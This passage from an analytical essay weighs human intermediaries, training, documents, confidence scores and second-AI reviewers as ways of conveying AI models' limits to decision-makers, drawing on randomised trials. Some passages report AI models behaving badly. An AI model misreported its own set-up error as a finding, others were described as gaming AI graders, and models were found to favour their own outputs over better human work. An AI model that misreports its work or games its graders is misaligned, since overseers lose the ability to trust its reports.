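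An adviser's best chance to influence the school strike was while the attack was being set up, as with Patriot's automatic mode, because advice is probably too late once the missiles are in the air. Just Security reports that three missiles struck the school compound in rapid succession. After the first strike, the principal reportedly moved the pupils to a prayer room, which the second then hit. Investigators still have to establish whether anyone reassessed the target between strikes or whether all three were programmed in advance.

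### Learning while the war continues

Advisers can also help between one day's strikes and the next if they can find out what went wrong. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. One of CNN's sources said officials knew the cause within days. An adviser on the next target list could have used that information to search for other old entries near former bases.

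Cohen reports that Central Command restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers and did not order the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the available intelligence on a strike. Sources told Cohen that this stage almost always follows a noteworthy strike and could have run alongside the investigation. A US official disagreed, saying that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that an independent body had to do the work. Investigators submitted their report in April to Central Command, where it remained in July.

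There may be good reasons to keep witness statements confidential while investigators assign blame, but those reasons don't apply to a warning that some targets on the list rest on ten-year-old information. Planners needed that warning while they were still choosing targets. Lewis told O'Connor that a military can't tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse if it doesn't assess the effects of its operations. An adviser who has no access to the results can't tell either.

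## Controlled trials of human intermediaries

Nobody can rerun the Minab strike with a full team of advisers, and the bank studies could not fully separate the effect of powerful risk officers from the effect of the banks' own caution. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning intermediaries to organisations at random. If the groups are large enough, the intermediary is the only systematic difference between them.

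Several research teams have run controlled trials with people who brought research evidence to health managers and doctors. None of these people explained the limits of an AI model, but they had the similar job of taking technical findings to someone with the authority to act and little time to read. The researchers had already found and checked the evidence, so the trials show whether a person can translate a finding, state it usefully and get a decision-maker to listen, but not whether that person can discover that a model is wrong. Knowledge brokers also usually urge managers to adopt something, while someone explaining the limits of an AI model often has to talk them out of relying on it.

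### A broker for Canada's health departments

The broker who spent a year with Canadian public health departments was working in a trial. Dobbins, Hanna and colleagues (2009), in *A randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of knowledge translation*, report that they invited all 141 departments in the country and that 108 took part. The subject was how to promote a healthy body weight in children. From seven good reviews of the research, the team drew up a list of 11 policies and programme features that had evidence behind them, such as setting goals for each participant. They then assigned 36 departments at random to each of three groups:

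- Registry: staff could look up the reviews, with short summaries, on a website.
- Messages: staff could use the website and also received one email a week for seven weeks, each linking to a review and its summary.
- Broker: staff had the website, the emails and a broker, who contacted them at least once a month, offered a visit of one or two days and ran workshops.

For the primary outcome, a manager in each department answered a single question, rating from 1 to 7 how far research had influenced a recent decision about these programmes. Ratings rose in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. The registry group had started at 5.4, which left limited room for improvement.

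The other outcome was the number of the 11 items that the department said it had in place:

| Group | Before | After | Change relative to registry group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | 6.5 | 6.2 | – |
| Messages | 5.5 | 6.9 | +1.67 |
| Broker | 6.5 | 6.1 | −0.19 |

The gain of 1.67 programmes for the messages was statistically significant, but it probably overstates their effect. The messages group started one programme behind the others, and groups that score low by chance tend to score higher the next time. At the end of the trial, the messages group was only about 0.7 of a programme ahead of the registry group.

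The broker's result is odd because the departments with a broker received the same seven emails. If the emails added 1.67 programmes, adding a broker somehow cancelled the benefit. Dobbins and colleagues suggest that the extra activity may have diluted the main message, or that teaching people to appraise research slowed their decisions during the year. The emails may also have had less effect than the figures suggest. The 95% confidence interval for the broker runs from a loss of 1.5 programmes to a gain of 1.1, so a modest benefit is still possible.

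### Where the broker seemed to help

Within that average, results varied with how highly each department had said it valued research evidence, again on a scale from 1 to 7. Among departments that scored about 4, the broker group improved most and the messages group improved a little. Among those that scored about 6, the messages group improved a lot and the broker group got slightly worse.

A plausible explanation is that departments that already valued research needed only a good summary, while the others needed someone to help them start using it. If the same is true of AI, a hospital with its own data scientists might need only the local test results, while one where nobody questions the model might need an intermediary. Unfortunately, organisations that put little value on evidence are also unlikely to pay for one.

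However, the pattern is too fragile to base plans on, because the differences were no longer significant when the researchers analysed several features of the departments together.

Departments in the trial also received very little of a broker's time. One full-time broker covered 30 English-speaking departments, or little more than an hour a week for each, including preparation. A second broker spent one day a week on six French-speaking departments. About 15% of the departments in the broker group never engaged, and another 15% did so only to a limited extent. In many of the rest, the broker dealt with just one decision-maker.

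The measurements were weak too. One person answered for each department, although several teams might be running programmes that this person knew little about. Because of staff turnover, 30% of departments had a different respondent at the end than at the start. Errors like these can easily hide a small effect. The results are therefore reasonable evidence against sharing one outside adviser among 30 organisations, but much weaker evidence about an adviser who works inside one organisation.

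### Hospital managers in Australia and New Zealand

Sarkies, Robins and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of knowledge brokering and recommendation dissemination*, used a more objective outcome, the amount of weekend therapy in hospitals' own records. Research suggested that hospitals should provide more weekend physiotherapy and occupational therapy in rehabilitation units, and almost none on general medical and surgical wards, but many hospitals did the reverse. The researchers recruited 45 hospitals or hospital networks, each with its own decision-makers, covering 833 wards. For a year, 15 carried on as usual, 16 received the recommendations in writing, and 14 received the same document and access to a broker by webinar, telephone and email.

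No organisation in the broker group or the usual-practice group moved closer to the recommendations. Three of the organisations that received only the document went from following neither recommendation to following one. No organisation followed both, before or after.

The trial was too small to show whether the document did better than the broker. The researchers had wanted 25 organisations in each group, and had assumed that half of those receiving help would comply fully. The confidence interval for the broker's effect ran from about −7,000 to +7,000, on a scale where 2 would be a large effect, so the main analysis produced no usable estimate. By chance, eight of the broker's 14 organisations already followed one of the recommendations, which left them less room to improve. The other six had plenty of room, but none of them improved.

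The broker's expertise was probably not the problem. According to *Translating evidence into practice*, an interview study from the same trial, the broker was an experienced occupational therapist who had managed a department and done research. In bank regulators' terms, the broker had expertise and independence but no standing, because managers had no obligation to engage. Only two organisations took part in more than two webinars, and the most common reason for staying away was a wish to make the decision internally.

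Managers welcomed the advice to expand weekend therapy in rehabilitation units but were less willing to cut it on other wards. Earlier research had found that staff saw such cuts as a threat to their professional identity. An intermediary who tells a department to stop using a model it has championed should expect the same reluctance.

### A broker alongside a software prompt

A third trial comes closer to AI because the broker supported the use of a computer system. *The effectiveness of generic emails versus a remote knowledge broker* (Minian, Ahad and colleagues, 2021) reports on 123 primary care teams in Ontario that help people stop smoking. The software screened each smoker for depression and prompted staff to offer those with signs of it a self-help guide on managing mood. Half the teams had a broker who gave tailored help by telephone and email, and the others received a standard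 monthly email.

Patients accepted the guide in 29% of cases with the broker and 27% with the emails, not a significant difference. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how many patients quit smoking, and the emails cost less. Both groups saw the same prompts, so the broker could only add to what the software had already achieved. The broker also encouraged staff to follow the software, so a trial of someone who explained when the prompts were wrong might turn out differently.

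Each of the three trials relied on one broker, or on one broker and a part-time colleague, so a weak result could be due to the job itself or to the person doing it.

### Visits to doctors

The evidence is better for a narrower job, the educational outreach visit, in which a trained person, often a pharmacist, visits doctors at work and discusses one or two things they could do differently. Drug companies' sales representatives had shown that this works well, and universities and health services borrowed the method to promote good prescribing.

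The 2007 Cochrane review *Educational outreach visits to change health care professional care for patients* covers 69 randomised trials with more than 15,000 health professionals. In the main comparison, the visits raised compliance with the desired practice by a median of 5.6 percentage points, and the middle half of the results lay between 3 and 9 points. For prescribing alone, the median was 4.8 points. If half of patients would receive the recommended drug without a visit, about 55% would receive it after one.

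Later studies had similar results. In *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing*, Rome, Dancel and colleagues (2025) reviewed research from 2007 to 2022 and found a median improvement of 4.0 points in the 36 studies least prone to bias. Visits alone produced a median improvement of 1.6 points, compared with 5.4 when they were combined with something else, such as figures on the doctor's own prescribing or reminders in the records system. One-on-one visits produced 6.8 points, compared with 3.0 for other arrangements. Both differences could be due to chance.

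Results varied widely around the medians. In Nepal, four short sessions raised health workers' adherence to guidelines on childhood diarrhoea by 48.5 points. In Lisbon, a single session on painkillers and a stomach drug made no significant difference. Nearly a third of the 36 studies found no significant improvement in any outcome they measured.

Visitors probably do better than brokers because they ask for less. A visitor asks the doctor who makes the decision for one change, which the doctor may have a chance to make every day. The Canadian broker tried to improve how whole departments used research, and those departments might revise a programme once a year. An intermediary who tells emergency doctors to ignore a missing sepsis alert in the first hour has a job more like the pharmacist's.

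### What the reviews of brokers found

In *Exploring the function and effectiveness of knowledge brokers* (2015), Bornbaum, Kornas and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of brokers in health settings. Only eight reported any effect on knowledge, skills or practice, and only two of those met the reviewers' standards. One was the Canadian trial. In the other, Russell and colleagues followed physiotherapists for a year after a six-month programme to promote four assessment tools. Afterwards, the physiotherapists knew more about all four tools and reported using three of them more.

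Bornbaum and colleagues point out that Russell's brokers worked in the same clinics as the physiotherapists, while the Canadian broker came from outside. This difference or the narrower task could explain the conflicting results. The physiotherapists' data were also self-reported. The two studies' findings on research culture differ too, since a strong research culture was associated with greater use of one of the tools.

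People who work with brokers tend to like them. Traynor, DeCorby and Dobbins, in *Knowledge brokering in public health*, interviewed 12 participants from the Canadian trial and staff from a later project in three Ontario departments. All of them described the experience as largely positive, and they variously called the broker a "mentor", a "champion" and a "cheerleader". In the later project, staff who worked closely with a broker improved on their own earlier scores by 2.8 points out of 36 on a measure of knowledge and skill. The interviewees may well have learned something, but across the whole trial their departments' programmes did not improve. An organisation that judges an intermediary by how much managers appreciate the help could keep paying for a post that changes no decisions.

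Randomised trials can have the same weakness if they measure opinions. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 96 US congressional offices to receive help connecting with scientists or to go without. Offices that received help reported valuing research more for understanding an issue. That is encouraging, but legislators can value research more without changing how they vote.

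### What effect to expect

If one outside adviser serves many organisations, a planner should assume no gain over a clear written message until someone shows otherwise. If an adviser speaks directly to the people making a frequent decision, a gain of four or five percentage points is a reasonable guess, and anything from zero to about ten would be unsurprising.

The value of a four-point improvement depends on the stakes. In the earlier cost-loss example, each correct warning saved 5 and the post cost 300. If the intermediary advises on 1,000 such decisions a year and improves 4% of them, the 40 better decisions save 200, and the organisation loses 100. To cover the cost of the post, each better decision would have to save at least 7.5, which is 50% more.

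Someone who explains an AI system's limits might do better than the brokers because the information is harder to ignore. A manager may doubt that foreign research on weekend physiotherapy applies to the local hospital, but would find it harder to dismiss a count of last month's false alarms on their own wards. But the brokers started with well-established findings, whereas an intermediary can misjudge the model and make good decisions worse.

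None of these figures applies to a bank's model reviewer who has the authority to restrict a model. Such a reviewer can change every decision that depends on the model without having to persuade each person who uses it.

### A trial of an AI intermediary

To find out what an intermediary adds, researchers could recruit sites that use the same model but have separate decision-makers, such as hospitals with the same sepsis alert. They would test the model at every site, then randomly assign the sites to three groups. The first would keep using the vendor's documents. The second would receive a one-page statement of the model's limits, with local error rates and a recommended action, updated whenever the model changed. The third would receive the same page and an on-site intermediary. Comparing the second and third groups would show what the intermediary adds to the page, a comparison on which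 the brokers did poorly.

Trials should measure what decision-makers do with the model's output, because a survey would repeat the Canadian trial's mistake. Live cases are hard to score, since treating a patient can change whether the alert looks correct. Researchers could instead give each site a set of past cases with known outcomes, including some the model got wrong, and count how often staff overrule the model. They should also check the logs of live decisions, in case people behave differently in an exercise.

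Controlled trials of human intermediaries have to count how often staff overrule correct outputs as well as wrong ones. Suppose the model is wrong in 100 cases out of 1,000, and the intermediary raises the share of errors that staff catch from 40% to 50%. That corrects ten more cases. But if staff also become more suspicious in general, and overrule 8% of the 900 correct outputs instead of 5%, they introduce 27 more errors. Counting only the errors caught would make the intermediary look successful. Weighting each kind of mistake by the harm it does would give a fairer result.

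The number of sites is the main difficulty. Decisions made at one site tend to resemble each other, so 50 decisions from one hospital tell researchers less than 50 decisions from 50 hospitals. The usual formula is

sites per group = n × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ] ÷ m

Here n is the number of decisions each group would need if they were all independent, m is the number of decisions measured at each site, and ρ is how strongly decisions at one site resemble each other, from 0 to 1. Sarkies and colleagues measured a ρ of 0.31 for wards under the same decision-makers. Individual judgements about a model's output might vary more within a site, which would make ρ lower. With 50 of the model's errors tested at each site, and the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the trial would need this many sites in each group:

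| Share of errors caught | If ρ is 0.05 | If ρ is 0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 40% to 45% | 106 | 496 |
| Rises from 40% to 50% | 27 | 125 |

Three groups of 106 make 318 sites, far more than most organisations have, though a vendor with hundreds of customers or a national health service could manage it. Rome and colleagues suggest a stepped-wedge trial, which may suit a gradual rollout. Every site eventually gets the intermediary, but in random order, so researchers can compare each site before and after the intermediary arrives, and also with sites still waiting. This can reduce the number of sites needed, although researchers would have to account for changes to the model during the rollout.

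The earlier trials suggest other precautions. Before assigning sites to groups, researchers should measure how staff at each site use the model, so that one group doesn't start with most of the sites that already use it well. They should employ a dozen or more intermediaries, so that the result doesn't depend on one person's talent. Sites should be required to meet with the intermediary whenever they review their alert threshold, because optional webinars attract few managers. If the researchers expect intermediaries to help most where staff rarely question the model, they should say so before the trial begins.

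Researchers should also check what the intermediaries tell people, for example by recording a sample of meetings and comparing each claim with the test results. *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, a review of how research reaches officials, warns that brokers are not neutral and may spin findings to suit their own agendas. The Dutch intelligence officers gave confident reasons that nobody had checked against the model. If sites with an intermediary did no better than sites with only the page, a hospital could keep the page and spend the intermediary's salary on more testing.

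## Replacing the person: training, documents and AI that states its own limits

Instead of using an intermediary, an organisation can provide a written page, train its decision-makers to judge a model for themselves, or choose a system that displays a confidence figure with each answer. The case for doing without a person is strong. An intermediary can attend only a few meetings a day, while a page reaches every ward at once and confidence figures are available at any hour. A manager who understands the model needs nobody to pass on its results, so nobody can replace those results unnoticed, as the Dutch intelligence officers did. In the Canadian trial, weekly emails alone did at least as well as weekly emails plus a broker.

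These substitutes help only if busy people notice the information and act on it correctly, and experiments give some reason to doubt that they will.

### Training the decision-maker

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people's background in AI affects their reliance on it. They showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of aircraft and gave them seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the opinion was correct.

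People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The figure peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

If the same curve describes one person learning over time, a short course could make a cautious manager rely on AI more. The study can't establish that, because it compared different people at a single moment. About half the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The best-informed participants may have rejected good advice along with the bad.

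In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, where every student learns about working with AI. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI was wrong about one of the easier pictures, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. The paper also gives lower rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, which appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong.

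West Point may deserve some of the credit, but people were not randomly assigned to attend it. The cadets were already better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft, compared with 52% for the public. They also took the test in 2025, when chatbots were far more familiar than when the public took it three years earlier. After the researchers controlled for group membership, a stronger background in AI did not significantly reduce errors. Something other than knowledge of AI may therefore have protected the cadets.

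Training can also make people too suspicious. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system of the warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down. The cadets were apparently no better than the public at accepting correct advice, and both groups were recorded as rejecting it in 44–45% of rounds. However, the totals suggest these figures include people who kept an answer the AI agreed with, so they are a poor measure of distrust.

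A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested physicians who had taken a course designed to teach them how to use language models. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* by Akhtar et al. (2025), describes training in what the models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians completed 20 hours of training and then worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to receive either sound suggestions or ones containing deliberate, clinically significant errors.

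The errors appeared in three of the six cases. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that physicians who received them averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. It gives the reduction as 14 percentage points rather than 11.6, presumably after a statistical adjustment. If the errors did not lower scores in the three cases without them, they lowered scores in the other three by about 23 points, twice the unadjusted difference. The physicians who received the errors also had a correct first-choice diagnosis less often, by 18.3 points.

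*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the paper on the trial, therefore shows that trained doctors who are free to ignore a model can still follow its wrong advice. But both groups had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse, or by how much.

Practice with a model's actual mistakes might teach more than a general course. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for medical students that combined a lecture on AI's limitations with diagnostic exercises using a chatbot. A hospital could build similar exercises from past cases that its own sepsis model got wrong. Someone would have to collect those cases and replace them whenever the model changed, and such work is already much of an informaticist's job.

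Training also takes more staff time than it seems to. If a full-time employee works 1,700 hours a year, a 20-hour course for 85 managers takes as many working hours as one intermediary works in a year. That time is well spent if the managers stay for years and use several models, but not if half of them move on within a year.

### What European law requires

The European Union has made training a legal duty through Article 4 of its AI Act, which originally required organisations that supply or use AI systems to ensure that their staff had adequate competence. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with measures to encourage training, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records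 a vote of 569 to 45 for a version that kept a duty on providers.

The final amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Providers and users must still take measures to support AI literacy among their employees and others acting on their behalf, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026). They no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level.

So the law now requires employers to act but doesn't specify what their staff must be able to do afterwards. This is reasonable for a rule that covers everyone from hospitals to small shops, because there is no agreed test of AI literacy that they could all use. It also means an executive shouldn't treat compliance as evidence that staff can spot a bad output. An employer could presumably satisfy much of the duty with a course like the one in Pakistan.

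### Documents

A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model's intended use, test results and known limits. AI companies publish longer versions, called system cards, with their major releases. One author can inform thousands of customers this way, and customers can quote the document to the developer if the model fails.

But publishing a card doesn't mean the person making a decision will see it. Epic's warning about sepsis scores in a patient's first hour fits on a page, but it helps only if emergency doctors know about it. A hospital could check whether they do in an afternoon by asking ten of them what it means when a patient who has just arrived has no alert.

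The aircraft experiments provide a small test of whether people act on written information about reliability. Participants read before some rounds that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and before others that it was still being tested. West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The warning made almost no difference to the comparable members of the public, who changed their answers 11.7% and 11.4% of the time.

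The cadets' response is encouraging, but those who relied more on the adviser described as well tested were trusting an official statement that had no bearing on whether its advice was correct. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct, regardless of the description, so that adviser was no more reliable than the other. Readers who take documents seriously are therefore more likely to be misled when a document is wrong or out of date.

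A developer's card also can't contain the facts that matter most locally, such as the number of false alarms on a particular ward or the risk at which a particular manager should act. Someone inside the organisation has to count the false alarms and ask about the risk threshold before writing a useful page.

### Explanations on the screen

An explanation shown with each prediction may have an advantage over a document, because the user doesn't have to remember anything. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested such explanations in a randomised study of hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of them saw an AI model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. Each clinician judged whether nine patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or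 chronic lung disease. The explanations were images showing which parts of the picture had influenced the model.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that a sound model's predictions and explanations together raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with working without AI. Models built to be biased, which relied on irrelevant features, made clinicians considerably less accurate. The explanations showed this fault, for instance by highlighting low bone density in patients over 80, but they did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

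To benefit from the images, a clinician had to recognise that the highlighted area was irrelevant to the diagnosis, conclude that the prediction was unreliable, and disregard a figure they had already seen. That is a lot to ask of someone while they are diagnosing a patient. An intermediary who had noticed the same pattern across many patients could have worked this out once and told everyone not to use the model for patients over 80. The study did not test such a message, so it is only a reasonable guess that the message would have worked better than the images.

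Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective explanation designs push people to check an output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An organisation could therefore ask clinicians to record their own diagnosis before the model reveals its prediction. This requires no explanation of the model, but it takes time on every case, including the large majority in which the model is right.

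Better models may make people check less. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An organisation may still be better off with the better model. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and staff catch 40 of them, so 60 get through. If a better model makes only ten errors and complacent staff catch one, nine get through. Because staff may check less, the manager should plan for the remaining errors to go unnoticed.

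### Asking the system how sure it is

An AI system that reports its own uncertainty has an advantage over training and documents because the uncertainty it reports can vary from case to case. For example, a language model can attach a confidence percentage to each answer, and a manager can check the doubtful ones.

Calibration alone doesn't make such percentages useful. Suppose a model gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. If it states 90% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but the manager has no idea which 100 are wrong. A second model, equally accurate, states 95% for 800 recommendations and 70% for the other 200, and both figures are correct:

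| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 760 | 40 |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | 60 |

A reviewer who recognises an error on inspection would find 60 errors by checking the 200 doubtful recommendations, compared with about 20 by checking 200 at random. Checking only the doubtful ones would miss the other 40 errors, which are among the recommendations that look safe.

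Under the cost-loss rule, a manager whose threshold is a 10% chance of error would check recommendations marked 70% likely to be correct and accept those marked 95%. If the ones marked 95% are actually wrong 15% of the time, the manager should check them too, but can't tell this from the screen. Someone has to compare past percentages with past results, and repeat the comparison when the model or the cases change.

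Errors are a harder problem when the model has no indication of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models for the research group Epoch AI. Astra set the models' text limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A confidence figure for that finding would have helped only if Astra had identified its own set-up as a possible source of error. The AI Security Institute's tests for cheating showed that asking a model directly doesn't settle the matter either.

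Users must also act on the percentage, which the students in LeClerc's road-salting experiment often failed to do when the risk was just above the threshold. A system could avoid this by holding back any recommendation below the manager's threshold until somebody checks it. The manager then chooses the threshold only once, but staff under pressure may start approving the held recommendations without reading them.

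### A second AI as the intermediary

A separate AI system could review the first one's recommendations and flag those the decision-maker should doubt. It could read every case file, and nerves would not keep it from contradicting a senior doctor, as they sometimes did with the nurses at Duke.

Having an AI critique each decision would also be cheap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) read and $40 per million written. Reading a 20,000-token case file and writing a 2,000-token critique would therefore cost 24 cents, or $240 for 1,000 decisions. A person who spent 15 minutes on each would need 250 hours. Longer work costs more. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* puts an earlier version, Claude Fable 5, at $4.24 per task for office work done by itself.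 Even at that price, 1,000 reviews would cost $4,240, far less than a year's salary.

How well an AI could do the work is changing quickly. In October 2026 the best two models met 65% of the standards that Epoch AI applies to its own employees' work. By mid-November Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the full standard on any task. The models struggled to pick out the key findings in research, which is close to what an intermediary has to do with a long test report. Astra's mistake with the text limit would also be worrying in a tester, because an executive who believed the report might have rejected a sound model.

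Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes a hiring study in which language models favoured résumés they had written, even when the researchers controlled for quality. In comparisons with résumés written by people, this bias ranged from 68% to 88% across major models. An AI reviewer that has to choose between its own recommendation and a nurse's objection may therefore favour the recommendation only because it produced it.

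More capable models may not solve this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce the bias and sometimes made it worse.

An organisation can avoid the most obvious form of self-preference by buying the reviewing model from a different company, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. Toloka, which sells testing and data to AI developers, found that when models from different laboratories both failed a task, they shared at least one identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. Toloka attributes these errors to the way current models read company policies.

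Suppose the first model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and the second also fails on 40 of those. At Toloka's rate, both models would make the same error in about 28 of the 40, compared with 12 at the baseline. A manager who investigated only the cases where the models differed would miss those shared errors. This calculation is rough, because Toloka studied office tasks and two models can share one error while disagreeing about something else.

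A model may also learn to produce work that its reviewer will approve. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but if developers train a model against an AI grader, its remaining errors will tend to be those the grader misses, and a similar reviewer could miss them too.

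As with a second reviewer of a target list, giving the second AI different evidence would probably help more than choosing one from a different developer. An AI given later laboratory results, for example, might catch a wrong entry in a patient's record as well as a reasoning error.

The organisation should then test the reviewer on past cases with known outcomes. Suppose it objects to 60 of the first model's 100 errors and to 45 of its 900 correct recommendations. Of those 105 objections, 57% are right. A person who spent 15 minutes on each would need about 26 hours instead of 250, and could use some of the time saved to look for errors among the other 895 cases. The organisation would still need a person, but one person could cover about nine times as many recommendations.

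### Comparing the substitutes with a person

| | Cost | Speed | Coverage | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Hours of every manager's time, repeated as staff leave | No delay | All decisions by trained staff, but only errors they can recognise | The decision-maker |
| Document | Low, after the testing | No delay if the reader has it to hand | Limits that somebody already knows about | Whoever approved the document |
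| Model's stated confidence | Very low, plus regular checks against results | No delay | Every output, except errors the model doesn't suspect | The decision-maker |
| Second AI | From cents to a few dollars per decision | Usually seconds or minutes | Every output, except errors both systems make | Whoever chose to rely on it |
| Intermediary | A salary | Minutes to days | Few individual decisions, but also faults nobody expected | The intermediary for the advice, the decision-maker for the result |

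An intermediary costs more and works more slowly than nearly all of these alternatives. The comparison is closer on coverage. An intermediary can't read 1,000 recommendations a day, but can ask why the model is in use at all, or notice that the records it relies on are ten years old. Training and documents mostly deal with faults that someone has already found. A second AI could look for new ones if the organisation gave it the necessary records and told it to look.

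The substitutes also fail in different ways, so an organisation can combine them. It can easily keep a page with the local false-alarm rate beside a system that withholds doubtful outputs, and staff who have practised on the model's past errors may read both more carefully. None of the experiments tested such a combination, and each extra warning takes attention away from the others.

Accountability is the hardest part to replace. A bank can ask a validator why a review was rushed, reward one for an unpopular warning, or dismiss one for hiding a fault. It can replace a second AI, but the replacement has nothing to lose by approving a bad model. An adviser with no authority also gives only limited protection, since the commander or executive still makes the decision. Whichever method the organisation uses, a named person has to decide how many errors are acceptable and have the power to switch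 the model off when it makes more.

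## Who reports the limits of AI inside the companies that build and buy it

In a growing number of organisations that buy AI, a chief AI officer decides whether to switch a model off. At the companies that build AI, the chief executive usually decides, with advice from safety staff and sometimes from outside reviewers. Most of these officers and advisers work for an organisation that gains from wider use of AI, which makes it harder for them to report bad news.

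### Chief AI officers

In March 2024 the US government told federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced that policy with memorandum M-25-21, which kept the post. The memorandum set stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had to test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards, or stop using it. The chief AI officer could waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would raise the overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work, but had to give reasons in writing and report the waiver to OMB.

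The same officer was supposed to get the agency to use more AI. In its summary of the memorandum, the White House called the officers "change agents and AI advocates". Granting a waiver gets a project running sooner, and an officer who refuses one has to explain the delay. Banks usually give these duties to different people. Reporting waivers to OMB helps, but an officer can avoid needing a waiver by deciding that a system isn't high-impact.

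These officers have good standing because large agencies had to give the post to a senior executive. Their expertise varies more, since an agency could add the title to its chief information officer's duties. A chief information officer may know the agency's computer systems well, but may also have bought the model in question.

Companies also appoint chief AI officers. In a 2025 IBM survey, 26% of organisations had one, up from 11% two years earlier. IBM reported that those organisations earned about 10% more on their AI spending than those without one. This is weak evidence that the officers caused the difference, because companies that profit from AI have more reason to appoint someone to run it, and IBM sells AI services.

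Return on spending is also a poor measure of how well someone reports a model's limits. Suppose an officer has to decide whether to approve each of ten projects. Nine will earn $1 million a year each. The tenth will also earn $1 million in most years, but has a one in ten chance each year of losing $30 million instead. On average it loses $2.1 million a year, so the officer should reject it. Yet in nine years out of ten, an officer who approves everything will report $10 million and a careful one $9 million. A board that judges officers by annual returns will usually promote the less careful officer.

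Hospitals face the same choice about what to reward. The clinical informaticists who want to lead AI governance propose to work with, or through, a chief AI officer, and a hospital could easily set that officer a target for the number of tools in use. It could instead apply the test used for bank reviewers and count the tools the officer has restricted or withdrawn in the past year. There seems to be no study comparing decisions at similar hospitals, companies or agencies with and without a chief AI officer, so nobody knows whether having one reduces errors.

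### Engineers from the vendor

AI vendors also place their own engineers alongside customers' staff. Palantir, which makes the Maven software used in the Iran war, popularised the practice and calls them forward-deployed engineers. OpenAI and Anthropic have since built similar teams. These engineers connect the model to the customer's data, test it on real tasks and adjust it until people can use it, so they are often the first to see it fail.

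A vendor that explains its model's limits also earns more when the customer uses the model more. According to OpenAI's published account of its work with the bank Morgan Stanley, experts graded the answers of an assistant built on GPT-4 before the bank's financial advisers relied on it, and the developers used the grades to improve it. That is a sound way to find limits, but the account's headline result is that more than 98% of adviser teams use the assistant. This figure suggests that advisers find the assistant helpful, but it does not measure how often the assistant misleads them.

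Vendors can reply, with some justification, that nobody else knows the system well enough to explain it. A vendor's engineer can ask the developers why a model behaves as it does, may have seen the same fault elsewhere, and can find out when an update will change the model. The Dutch intelligence officers lacked this kind of help. Vendors also have a reason to disclose serious faults, since they may lose the contract if the customer discovers that an engineer hid one.

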